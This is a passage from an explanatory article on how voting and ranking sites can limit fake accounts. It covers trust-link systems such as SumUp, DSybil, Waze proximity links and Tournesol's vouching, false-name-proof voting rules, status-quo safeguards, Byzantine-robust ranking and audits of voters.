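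Turnout is more ambiguous evidence. Belgium cast 10% more votes in the 2025 final than in the 2024 final, while its Flemish audience fell by 23%. People answering an appeal to vote without watching the show could explain this pattern, but so could casual viewers switching off while keen fans stayed, or more people getting used to online voting, which Belgium had introduced only in 2024.

The timing of votes is similarly weak evidence of a campaign. In 2024 and 2025, voting in the final opened at the start of the show, so people could vote before seeing the songs performed. A burst of early votes might come from a campaign, but it might also come from fans, who have often known the songs for months. Several payment cards used on one device are stronger evidence that one person is voting as many, but a family sharing a tablet would produce the same pattern.

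Investigators have learned more from the campaigns than from the votes, because a public appeal has to be visible to the people it targets. Journalists at Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, found the Israeli advertisements in Google's public ad library. The library shows who asked for votes but not who responded, and it does not include appeals by email and text message, both of which the Norwegian group used.

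## Digg, Waze and Tournesol: limiting fakes through trust links

Eurovision charges for extra votes. A free site can instead require the trust of real people, which attackers find hard to get. A *trust link* is a recorded sign that one participant vouches for or has met another. An *attack link* is a trust link from an honest participant to an account the attacker controls. If a vote counts only when trust links connect the voter to someone the operator trusts, the attacker's influence depends on the number of attack links, and opening more accounts does not increase it.

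Suppose Ann runs a voting site. She trusts Ben and Carla, Ben trusts Dev and Elif, and Carla trusts Farid and Grace. An attacker opens 1,000 accounts and links them all to one another, so the fakes have far more links than anyone else. But only one honest person, Dev, has linked to any of them. If every vote has to travel along links to Ann, and each link carries one vote, the 1,000 fakes get one vote in total. Another 1,000 accounts would not change this, but the fakes would get a second vote if a second honest person carelessly linked to one of them.

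Ann has only two links, so she can receive only two votes from the whole network, which makes the scheme useless as it stands. Allowing every link to carry more votes would let in more honest votes, but also more fake ones.

### SumUp: wide links near the centre, narrow ones further out

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) addresses this problem with SumUp, a system that starts from a trusted *vote collector*, here Ann, and widens only the links close to her.

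To make room for six votes, SumUp gives Ann six tickets. She passes three to Ben and three to Carla. Each of them keeps one and passes on the other two, so Dev, Elif, Farid and Grace get one each. Each link can carry one more vote than the number of tickets passed along it, except Ann's own links, which can carry only as many votes as tickets. Ann's links can therefore carry three votes each, Ben's and Carla's links to the next four people can carry two, and every link further out can carry one. SumUp then looks for a path to Ann for each vote and counts the vote if every link on the path still has room.

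The fakes behind Dev still have only one vote. If Ben, rather than Dev, had linked to the attacker, they would have two, and if Ann had, they could cast three of the six votes. SumUp therefore hands out as few tickets as it can. It starts with 100 and doubles the number whenever the votes collected exceed half the number of tickets.

If attack links fall at random, few of them will be near the collector. The chance that at least one starts inside the region that receives tickets is less than the number of attack links times the number of tickets, divided by the number of users. With 100 attack links, 800 tickets and 446,000 users, the chance is below 18%. SumUp also ignores all but about three of the links pointing to any one account, so a fake with hundreds of honest friends gains little from most of them.

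With SumUp, an attacker still needs about as many fake votes as without it. Overturning a lead of 40 takes 41, but getting those votes counted requires about 41 attack links, whereas 41 fake accounts would otherwise be enough.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp by simulating attacks with 100 attack links on the networks of YouTube (446,000 users) and Flickr (1.5 million), and on an artificial network of three million. On average, SumUp counted about one fake vote per attack link, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. When fewer than 1% of them voted, it counted more than 90% of the honest votes. An earlier system, SybilLimit, which decides which accounts to admit rather than which votes to count, let in about 30 fakes per attack link on the YouTube network.

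Some bad cases don't show up in the averages. In one simulation, one of the collector's four links led straight to the attacker, who cast 800 fake votes against 400 honest voters. SumUp therefore lets the collector mark votes as malicious, then penalises every link on the path those votes took, because an attacker can easily replace a penalised account. One correction cut the fake votes from 800 to 97, and after about 22 rounds none were left, while SumUp still counted more than 80% of the honest votes.

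This remedy works best when a vote can be plainly wrong, such as a vote for a file that contains a virus. A collector who penalised votes for a mediocre restaurant would impose a personal taste on everyone. The main simulations placed attack links at random, but a real attacker who knows who the collector is can try to befriend people close to the collector in the network.

### The test on Digg

Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to nearly four years of votes on Digg, up to September 2008. They used the account of Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector and treated "follow" links as trust links. For each of 137,480 articles that reached the front page, they calculated how many of its earlier votes SumUp would have counted.

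For about 800 articles, it would have counted fewer than half of the votes. Nobody knew which Digg accounts were fake, so the researchers inspected a random 30 of these articles by hand. In ten of them, more than 30% of the votes came from accounts registered on the day the article was submitted. Four had suspiciously few votes in total, one was an advertisement, and the other 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack. The researchers concluded that at least half of the suspicious articles showed strong evidence of Sybil attacks.

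That is too confident, because SumUp can't count votes from accounts that nobody follows, and new accounts rarely have followers. The articles it picks out therefore tend to have many new voters, whether those voters are fakes or real people who joined Digg to support a story they liked. Other evidence points more strongly to fakes. Articles with a smaller share of counted votes later received more negative votes from readers. In five cases, one voter had links to about 30 accounts that voted for the same article, had similar usernames and had all joined on the day it appeared.

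### Fakes that make real friends

SumUp protects a ranking only if honest people seldom link to strangers. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, checked this on Renren, then the largest social network in China, using about 660,000 accounts that the company had banned as fakes. More than 70% of the fakes had befriended real people and had no link to any other fake. In a smaller sample, users accepted 26% of friend requests from fakes, compared with 79% from ordinary people, but a fake can send a great many requests.

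The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million links to real users (attack links), or 155 attack links per fake. On such a network, SumUp could limit fake votes to about one per attack link and still be no use, because every fake could vote without reaching that limit.

Fake accounts on Renren mostly advertised products, so unlike accounts used to rig a vote, they needed an audience. On Digg, most of the votes SumUp rejected came from outside the well-connected part of the network. But Digg was not using SumUp, so attackers had no reason to collect links, as they would have if the site had started to require them.

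What did give the Renren fakes away was their behaviour. They sent many requests, strangers turned most of them down, and their friends rarely knew one another. A simple rule based on these signs caught 98.7% of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 real users. If Renren had applied that rule to all of its 120 million accounts, 0.5% would have been about 600,000 real people, nearly as many as all the fakes in the study. (The live version adjusted its thresholds as it ran, and Renren used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.)

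Later work on link-based detection has not resolved this problem. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) notes that existing methods usually assume very few attack links. It proposes using information about which users resist fakes' requests to find likely attack links before a detector runs. In *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2024), researchers trained a neural network on simulated attacks with eight attack links per fake, or 20 in a test using Facebook data, which is still far fewer than 155.

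### Learning from helpful votes

Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, argue that trust links are too weak for recommendation sites because so few people vote on any one item. Take a million honest users with ten links each, of whom 1%, or 10,000, vote on a story. An attacker who hijacks 1,000 accounts gets about 10,000 links from honest people, enough to match all the honest voters. (SumUp's limit of about three links per account would reduce this to roughly 3,000, so the attacker would have to hijack about three times as many accounts.)

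Their alternative, DSybil, needs no links. It works for one reader at a time and learns which voters have been useful to that reader. Every voter starts with zero trust. When the reader wants a story, DSybil adds up the trust of the voters behind each candidate and recommends one whose total passes a threshold. If none does, it picks a story at random. When a random pick turns out to be good, DSybil splits a small amount of trust among its voters who have none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. When any recommendation turns out to be bad, it halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

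DSybil doesn't raise a reader's trust in those who voted for a good story if the story was already over the threshold, because the reader didn't need more help to find it. This stops fakes from building a reputation by voting for favourites. Unlike filters that reward agreement with the crowd, DSybil compares votes with the reader's own verdicts, so fakes can't gain trust by outnumbering everyone else.

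In the worst case, the number of bad recommendations DSybil makes grows with the logarithm of the number of fakes, so multiplying the fakes by a thousand adds only a fixed number of bad recommendations. Yu and colleagues calculated this worst case from a year of Digg votes, where the average story had 1,239 honest votes. With up to ten billion fake votes on any story, at most about 12% of a reader's recommendations would be bad. That limit falls to about 6% if the reader had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and 4% after a month. They assumed that half the stories were good and that one user in 100 shared the reader's taste.

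DSybil does not solve the problem of a public ranking, because it gives each reader personal recommendations based on their past verdicts. Someone who visits a site once to see the top ten restaurants has given no verdicts for it to use.

### Waze: links that require a meeting

An operator can also make trust links harder to obtain. On Waze, a navigation app, drivers' phones report their speed and location, and software posing as many phones can fake a traffic jam. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposed creating a link only when two phones have been physically close. Waze would ask one phone to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and the other would prove it was nearby by sending the code back to Waze. In road tests at about 65 miles an hour, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were within 80 metres.

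A phone that exists only in software can't physically pass a driver, so the attacker has to carry real phones past drivers and connect the fakes to the carried phones. To find fakes, Wang and colleagues used the SybilRank algorithm. It calculates how likely a short random walk along the links is to end at each account if it starts from one of a few trusted points, such as public Wi-Fi networks. Accounts rank lowest when this probability is low for their number of links.

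The researchers simulated 10,000 real users and measured how often a randomly chosen fake ranked below a randomly chosen real user. A perfect detector would score 100%, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Fakes | Attacker's real phones | Attack links | Fake ranked below real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50,000 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 50,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50,000 | over 98% |
| 3,000 | 500 | 60,000 | under 75% |

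To keep 3,000 fakes hard to tell apart from real users, the attacker needed about 60,000 attack links spread over 500 phones, or about 20 links per fake and 120 per phone. The number of phones mattered more than the number of links, since 50,000 links through a single phone did almost nothing to hide 1,000 fakes.

Those 3,000 fakes would make up 23% of all accounts, far more than most attacks on a close vote require. Small groups of fakes were somewhat harder to detect, and a few dozen can reverse an opinion poll. Flagging accounts also catches real people. In a simulation with 1,000 fakes, the researchers marked the bottom 10% of the list as fake. That was 1,100 accounts, so at least 100 belonged to real people.

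These results are about a decade old and come from an artificial network, and Wang and colleagues warn that the numbers could differ in a real city. The links make it expensive to simulate thousands of phones in software, but they are weaker evidence than friendships because someone who can afford 500 real phones can collect links without having to persuade anyone.

### Tournesol: verified addresses, vouching and limited votes

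*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that limits an attacker's influence at several stages. The system runs Tournesol, a website where people compare two YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely.

A user gets a trust score of 1 by verifying an email address at a domain where one person can't easily obtain many addresses, such as the World Health Organization's. A Proton Mail address does not count, because anyone can open several. Users with trust can vouch for others. If someone with a trust score of t vouches for k people, each of them receives

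0.8t / (5 + k).

A verified user who vouches for one person gives them about 0.13. Vouching for five people gives each 0.08, and vouching for 1,000 gives each 0.0008. The total never reaches 0.8, however many people the user vouches for. The 5 in the formula keeps a second or third vouch from taking much away from the earlier ones.

Fakes can vouch for more fakes, but at each step they pass on less than 80% of the trust they received. All the fakes backed by one dishonest verified user therefore share at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4 units of trust. With the user's own unit, the group has at most 5, as much as five verified people, however many fakes there are.

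Tournesol's users wanted people without trust to have some say too. Solidago therefore gives them voting rights, but limits the extra rights on each video to 2 units plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who has rated it. If 20 verified users have rated a video, the untrusted accounts share at most 4 units (2 + 20/10).

| Untrusted accounts rating the video | Voting right of each | Combined right of the honest newcomers |
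|---|---|---|
| 4 newcomers | 1 | 4 |
| 10 newcomers | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10 newcomers and 990 fakes | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The 990 fakes can't outvote the 20 verified users, but they take almost all of the newcomers' influence. They can have more effect on videos with few ratings. If only two verified users have rated a video, the untrusted accounts share up to 2.2 units and can outweigh those two users. By September 2024, Tournesol had over 190,000 comparisons covering more than 35,000 videos. Each video appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, so many videos probably had only a handful of raters.

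Solidago also limits how far each unit of voting right can shift a video's score. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model to turn each person's comparisons into scores, then puts everyone's scores on a common scale. When it combines them, one unit shifts the score by at most 0.1, however extreme that person's opinion is. The site displays a combined score x as 100x/√(1 + x²), which is always between −100 and 100. One verified user can therefore move a video from 0 to at most about 10, and untrusted accounts sharing 2 units can move it to at most about 20.

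Someone who rates two videos can raise one and lower the other, narrowing the gap between the videos' combined scores by at most 0.2 per unit of trust. Overturning a lead of 1 therefore takes at least 5 units, the most trust that one dishonest verified user can have. A tighter limit would give more protection, but Hoang and colleagues found in simulations that it made the scores less accurate when most users were trustworthy.

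In those simulations, every verified user was honest, so they did not test an attack from inside a trusted domain. The calculation also relies on organisations giving each person only one address. An employee who could create 100 addresses at a recognised domain would start with 100 units instead of one.

### Who loses influence

Limiting votes through trust links also excludes votes from real people who have few links. On Digg, 12% of the votes came from accounts outside the main connected network, and SumUp would have left most of these uncounted. If most people without links support the same option, excluding them can change the winner, just as uneven false positives can.

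A real community with few outside contacts can also look like a group of fakes. If 1,000 people who share a language have only 50 links from the rest of a site, and the collector is outside their group, SumUp will count at most about 50 of their votes. An operator can choose collectors in several communities, and Wang and colleagues also recommend placing trusted points in different areas. But the operator then has to decide which communities should have a collector.

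Digg has recently gone to the opposite extreme from open voting. It reopened in January 2026 and closed two months later, after banning tens of thousands of accounts, according to iPhone in Canada's *New Digg Shuts Down, Founder Kevin Rose Returns to Save the Site* (2026). Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that the site has since returned as a news service that follows 1,000 people in AI, whom it found through their connections on X. If only those people's activity counts, neither fake accounts nor ordinary readers would have any influence, however many there were. Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, has not explained how the new site keeps bots out.

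Attackers can also buy links. The Facebook account that Viswanath and colleagues found on sale for $150 had 5,000 real friends, so each friend cost three cents. If a site treated Facebook friendships as trust links and did not limit links per account, one such account could carry all 41 fake votes in the earlier example. With a limit of three links per account, the attacker would need 14 accounts, which would cost $2,100. That is about 200 times the price of 41 American text-message verifications, but a restaurant owner might still think it worth paying.

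### Proof of personhood

*Proof-of-personhood* schemes try to give each person exactly one credential. A site could use the credential as a trust link, much as Tournesol uses a verified email address. World ID scans a person's iris and checks that it isn't already registered. Idena asks everyone to solve puzzles during the same two-minute window, so that one person doesn't have time to solve them for several accounts. Other schemes ask people to attend in-person meetings that are all held at the same time, so that nobody can attend more than one.

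Each of these methods can fail. Face recognition on phones has mistaken people for their siblings, and false matches become more common as a register grows. If a face scanner wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, a new user would match about 100 people in a register of 100 million. The operator would then have to turn away honest people or loosen the test and let some people register twice. AI systems can already solve some puzzles, including some CAPTCHAs. When a scheme relies on friends to confirm an identity, someone can present a separate identity to each of several groups of friends, and no group can easily find out about the other identities.

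Even a perfect check at registration only limits how many credentials each person receives. If people can hand over their credentials, an attacker can buy them from 41 people and cast 41 votes.

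## Voting rules that keep a guarantee when some voters are fake

Trust links and identity checks can keep the share of fakes low, but they seldom eliminate them. Theorists have therefore looked for voting rules that still work when some voters are fake. They started with the more ambitious goal of finding rules that give nobody a reason to create a fake.

### Rules under which a second vote never helps

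A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter ever gains by casting extra votes, however the others vote. It satisfies *participation* if no voter ever gains by staying away, and it is *neutral* if it treats all options alike. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that meets all three conditions and ignores who cast which ballot, including rules that use chance. They all work as follows:

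- With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random.
- Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If even one voter disagrees, a fair coin decides between them.

The case of two options, A and B, shows why. When each has at least one supporter, another vote for A can't raise A's chance of winning, because an existing supporter of A would then gain by casting it under a fake name. It can't lower A's chance either, because a new supporter would then do better to stay away. The same argument applies to B, so neither option's chance depends on how many votes each has, as long as both have at least one. Neutrality requires a 50% chance when each has one vote, so the chance must be 50% for every other such split too. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules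 with Costly Voting* that even a vote of 100 to 1 is decided by a coin toss.

With three options, even an option that everyone puts first wins at most two thirds of the time, because the rule draws the other two options one time in three. If a single voter in a million puts it last, its chance falls to one third, the same as if nobody had voted. (Later papers often shorten the theorem to "a unanimous choice wins, otherwise pick at random", which fits only the case of two options.)

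*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no deterministic rule meets all three conditions if voters may rank the options in any order. Giving up neutrality makes such a rule possible, for example one that keeps the status quo unless every voter wants a change. Nobody gains from voting twice under this rule, since one objection already blocks the change, but every fake voter also gets a veto.

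These results require that extra votes never benefit the person who casts them, whatever everyone else does. For auctions, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, found that more designs are possible under a weaker requirement, that extra identities don't benefit a participant on average when everyone else is honest.

### What a price per extra vote changes

The impossibility result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule for two options when each voter's first vote is free and every further vote costs c. They measure c relative to what is at stake, so c = 0.15 means that an extra vote costs 15% of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have some votes, the leader wins with probability

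1/2 + c × lead,

up to a maximum of 100%. With c = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning, a lead of two gives 80%, three gives 95%, and four or more make victory certain. An extra vote adds at most 15 percentage points, which is worth no more than it costs. No other rule that meets the same conditions gives the leader a better chance at any split of the votes.

The outcome no longer depends on chance once the lead reaches 1/(2c) votes. This threshold stays fixed while the typical lead grows with the number of voters, so the majority almost always wins when there are enough voters.

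The required crowd size depends on c, which can be tiny. If an account costs 26 cents and winning is worth $100, c is 0.0026, and any lead above 192 votes is safe. If winning is worth $10,000, a safe lead is about 19,000 votes. At that value, a typical lead of 800 among a million voters who each toss a coin would win only 52% of the time.

The operator has to set c for the voter with the most at stake. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) shows that costs may differ between voters as long as the operator knows a lower bound on them. But a single restaurant owner with much to gain pushes that bound towards zero, which brings the result closer to a coin toss for everyone.

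Bulk discounts have a similar effect. In the 2014 version, if each further identity costs less than the one before, a leader with a votes beats a rival with b votes with probability 1/2 + c(a) − c(b), where c(t) is the total cost of t identities. If c(t) = 0.02(√t − 1), a lead of 520 to 480 wins 52% of the time. If every extra identity cost as much as the second one, the same lead would win 83% of the time.

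The rule also fails when supporters share the cost of extra votes. If A and B have two votes each and c is 0.15, two extra votes raise A's chance from 50% to 80%. Each of A's two supporters gains 0.30 and pays only 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also prevents this, but under it a two-to-one majority wins only about 60% of the time at c = 0.15, however many people vote, which is little better than a coin flip.

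With three options, they found a best rule only by assuming that voters care only about their favourite and that every option gets at least one vote. They found none for four or more options. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, instead has the operator verify only some identities, and works out when that is enough to make extra identities pointless.

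### Giving the status quo an advantage

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) allows for a share s of the voters being fake and protects the status quo from them, rather than trying to remove the incentive to create fakes.

This requires every vote to include the status quo as an option, which *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2017) had already recommended for other reasons. In one of its examples, which comes from earlier work by Richelson, nine voters choose among three proposals. Four rank C first, three rank A first and two rank B first, and all nine rank the status quo second. Plurality elects C, although five of the nine voters prefer the status quo to C.

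Shahaf and colleagues ask for two guarantees:

- *Safety*: fakes can't bring about a change that the honest voters would have rejected by themselves.
- *Liveness*: honest voters can still bring about a change, whatever the fakes do, if enough of them agree.

A rule that never changes anything is perfectly safe, so safety is worth little without liveness.

For a yes-or-no vote on one proposal, the required majority follows from the worst case. Let N be the number of votes, of which sN are fake, and suppose all the fakes vote yes. The proposal deserves to pass only if more than half of the (1 − s)N honest voters want it. The yes votes must therefore exceed

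sN + (1 − s)N/2 = (1 + s)N/2.

The worst case for liveness is that all the fakes vote no. Only honest voters then vote yes, giving at most (1 − s)N yes votes. This exceeds (1 + s)N/2 only if s is below one third. If s is one third or more, the fakes can block any change, even one that every honest voter wants, but they still can't force one through.

| Share of fakes | Yes votes must exceed (all votes) | Honest support must exceed, if all fakes vote no |
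|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100%, so nothing can pass |

In terms of vote counts, the same rule has the operator add one no vote for every fake voter there might be, and then a simple majority decides. If there might be F fakes, a change is sure to pass only when honest yes votes outnumber honest no votes by more than 2F, because that lead must outweigh the F added no votes and up to F fake no votes.

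In the vote that A won by 520 to 480, 41 fakes were enough to elect B. If A is the status quo, adding 41 no votes prevents this, because B then loses by 561 to 521. But the rule also protects the status quo when most honest voters want to change it. If B is the status quo, A gets 520 votes against 480 real and 41 added no votes, so the change fails by one vote even with no fakes.

The one-third limit applies when honest voters are unanimous, but far fewer fakes can block a change when honest opinion is divided. If a million honest voters each decided by coin toss, the winning side would typically lead by 800 votes. Under a rule designed to withstand 400 fakes, 400 fakes could block a change with that lead, whereas blocking it in an ordinary majority vote would take 800.

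Conitzer's theorem does not apply to Shahaf and colleagues' rule because the rule is not neutral. The rule also gives a weaker guarantee, since someone who opposes a popular change can still gain by opening more accounts.

### When honest people stay at home

The derivation assumes that everyone votes. Shahaf and colleagues acknowledge that fakes have a clear incentive to vote, while real people may be less motivated. If real people abstain, the fakes' share of the votes increases.

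Suppose a site has 900 honest members and 100 fake ones, and a change needs 55% of the votes cast. If only half of the honest members vote, the fakes cast 100 of 550 votes, or 18%. A proposal then passes with 303 votes, of which 100 may be fake. The other 203 are only 45% of the honest voters, so the rule is no longer safe. The operator has to raise the threshold to 59% to make it safe again. If only 200 honest members vote, the fakes cast a third of the votes and can block every proposal under any threshold high enough to be safe.

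Adding a fixed number of no votes avoids recalculating the threshold. With 100 extra no votes, the fakes can't force a change, whatever the turnout. But honest voters still need a lead of more than 200 votes to guarantee one. That requires 61% support when all 900 of them vote and 72% when 450 do.

Even this protects only the honest people who vote. If most of those who stay away oppose the change, it can pass against the wishes of most honest members. An operator could prevent that by counting every absent member as a no vote, so a change would need support from more than 550 of the 1,000 accounts. But if half of the honest members were absent, only 550 accounts would vote, and nothing could pass. Shahaf and colleagues suggest letting people delegate their votes, which would help if absent members chose a delegate.

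### Several proposals, or a number

When there are several proposals, Shahaf and colleagues first discard those that don't beat the status quo by the required majority. A proposal then wins if it beats each of the others by the same majority. If none does, the status quo stays. Liveness again requires that fakes make up less than a third of the voters.

Under this rule, the status quo can win even when there are no fakes and everyone likes it least. Suppose everyone prefers both X and Y to the status quo, and 52% prefer X to Y. If the operator allows for 10% fakes, X needs 55% against Y and doesn't get it, so the status quo wins. A more permissive version picks one of the proposals that beat the status quo, so it would choose X or Y.

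For votes on a number, the rule discards extreme votes. A club with 27 honest members votes on its annual fee, which is now $10. Thirteen want to keep it at $10, one wants $12 and thirteen want $15, so the median is $12. Three fakes who vote for $1,000 move the median to $15. If the operator allows for 10% fakes, the rule drops the highest three of the 30 votes and takes the median of the rest, which is $12 again. Three fakes who vote for $10 can still keep the fee where it is. (For a proposed decrease, the rule drops the lowest votes instead.)

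A ranking site could treat its last published order as the status quo and swap two restaurants only when the lower one leads by a large enough margin. This would stop small groups of fakes from changing an established order. It would also protect an order that fakes had created, so an attacker who acted before the first ranking was published would benefit. A contest like Eurovision has to choose a new winner every year, so it has no status quo to keep.

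### Recovering a full ranking from comparisons

In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) try to recover the scores of all the items at once from pairwise comparisons, some of them made by Byzantine voters. In computer science, *Byzantine* participants may do anything, including conspire. Here they are also assumed to know the true scores, the algorithm and every honest vote. The honest voters all follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores.

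Rank Centrality, an existing method, scores each item by how much time an imaginary walker spends there while moving from item to item, usually to one that voters preferred. With honest voters and enough comparisons, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. Datar and colleagues proved that this guarantee can fail if any fixed share of the voters always backs the weaker item.

Their own algorithm removes suspicious voters first. For each item, a random group of voters compares that item with the same set of rivals, and the algorithm checks for voters whose answers are far from the group's median. If an item and its 16 rivals are all equally good, an honest voter prefers the item about eight times, with a standard deviation of two. A fake voter who prefers it all 16 times is four standard deviations above the median and easy to spot.

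A cleverer fake votes for the item against eight of its rivals and against it in the other eight comparisons. The item then has eight wins in total, which looks normal. But the difference between its wins in the two halves is also eight, while for honest voters this difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of two. The algorithm therefore has to check every way of dividing the rivals, which means 65,536 combinations for 16 rivals. A faster version splits the rivals into small groups and checks each group separately.

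The algorithm recovers the scores, with an error that shrinks as the ranking grows, as long as fewer than half of the voters are Byzantine. No algorithm can do this for all possible scores once half of the voters are Byzantine, because if half follow one set of scores and half follow another, the votes look the same whichever half is honest.

The limit is one half here, compared with one third for the status-quo rule, because the model makes a much stronger assumption about honest people, that they disagree only by chance. Their answers therefore form a common pattern that a filter can recognise. In an ordinary vote, honest people want different things, so a fake voter's "no" looks the same as an honest voter's. If 30% of the honest users of a chatbot leaderboard preferred short answers and the rest preferred long ones, the filter could treat the 30% as attackers, as the agreement filters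 on labelling sites can.

The operator must also choose the pairs at random, assign them to voters in advance, and get each voter to compare one item with many others. A company that pays people to label data could arrange this, but a site whose visitors cast three or four votes each could not. The proof also requires many more comparisons as the share of fake voters approaches one half, with 16 times as many at 40% as at 10%.

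The proof has another practical problem, which Datar and colleagues point out themselves. Its threshold for calling a voter suspicious is so lenient that the fast algorithm removes nobody unless the ranking has more than about 10²¹ items. For their experiments, they used a stricter threshold that the proof does not cover.

With that change, the algorithm worked fairly well on 200 artificial items with 100 voters per pair. When about 30% of the voters always backed the weaker item, Rank Centrality produced an order that was no better than random. The new algorithm did better against all four attacks the researchers tried. It did worst when all the fakes voted according to the same random order, and even then its error was about half that of Rank Centrality.

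They also tested the new algorithm using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It estimated the scores more accurately in most cases, but improved the order only slightly, because five of the ten kinds had similar scores. The guarantee limits the total error over all the scores, and the algorithm by design keeps voters who have little effect on that total. On real leaderboards, where the top places are often close, a few fake voters who behave almost normally could therefore still swap first and second place.

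### Estimating the share of fakes by audit

The status-quo rule works only if someone supplies an upper limit on s, and the ranking algorithm works only if most voters are honest. The votes alone don't show how many voters are fake, so they can't confirm either condition. For example, a result of 550 to 450 could come from 1,000 honest people or from 900 honest people and 100 fakes.

Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random and checking each one, for example by looking at their Facebook profile. The operator can then calculate a limit that the true share of fake voters is unlikely to exceed. The table gives these limits at 95% confidence, assuming the auditor makes no mistakes.

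| Voters audited | Limit on s if none is fake | Limit on s if 5% are fake | Yes votes needed in the 5% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 55.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 8.4% | 54.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6.3% | 53.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.4% | 52.7% |

If an audit of n voters finds no fakes, the limit on s is about 3/n. A change is safe if its lead, as a share of all votes, is larger than this limit. A 4-point lead therefore requires auditing about 75 voters and finding no fakes. If a million voters choose by coin toss, the typical lead is 0.08% of the votes, which requires auditing about 3,750 voters with the same result. This percentage shrinks as the number of voters grows, so the number of audits needed grows with the square root of the number of voters, as does the number of fakes needed to change the result.

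The audit must sample from the accounts that voted on the question, because fakes can make up a far larger share of the votes than of all accounts. It must also take place after voting closes, or the attacker can add accounts after the audit.

Profiles are weak evidence that a voter is real, since attackers can buy old accounts with thousands of friends. An operator could instead ask the sampled voters to prove their identity, but some won't answer. Suppose 180 out of 200 prove they are real and 20 never reply. If the operator ignores the 20, the upper limit on s, the share of fake voters, is 1.7%. If the operator counts all 20 as fake, the limit is 14%, and a change needs 57% of the votes. A guarantee should use the 14% limit, because fakes are the least likely to reply.

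Auditors can also miss fakes, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. Suppose 10% of the voters are fake but the auditors recognise only half of them. In a sample of 10,000 they find about 500, so the operator sets the limit at 5.4% and requires 52.7% of the votes. If all the fakes vote yes, a change can pass with the support of just over 47% of the honest voters. If the operator knew that auditors miss half of the fakes, it could double the estimate. But the miss rate is usually measured by testing auditors on fakes that have already been caught, which may be easier to recognise than the rest.

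*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) proposes a statistical test that works without identifying the fakes. It assumes that each voter independently draws a number of identities from some distribution, and checks whether the result is still convincing. Suppose 99% of voters have one identity and 1% have 20. If two options are equally popular, the lead in a vote with 1,000 ballots has a standard deviation of about 65, compared with 32 if everyone had one identity, so a lead of 64 votes is much weaker evidence than it seems. The operator still has to know the distribution, and the calculation assumes that supporters of both options are equally likely to cheat, which doesn't fit a case where one restaurant owner votes the same way from 41 accounts.
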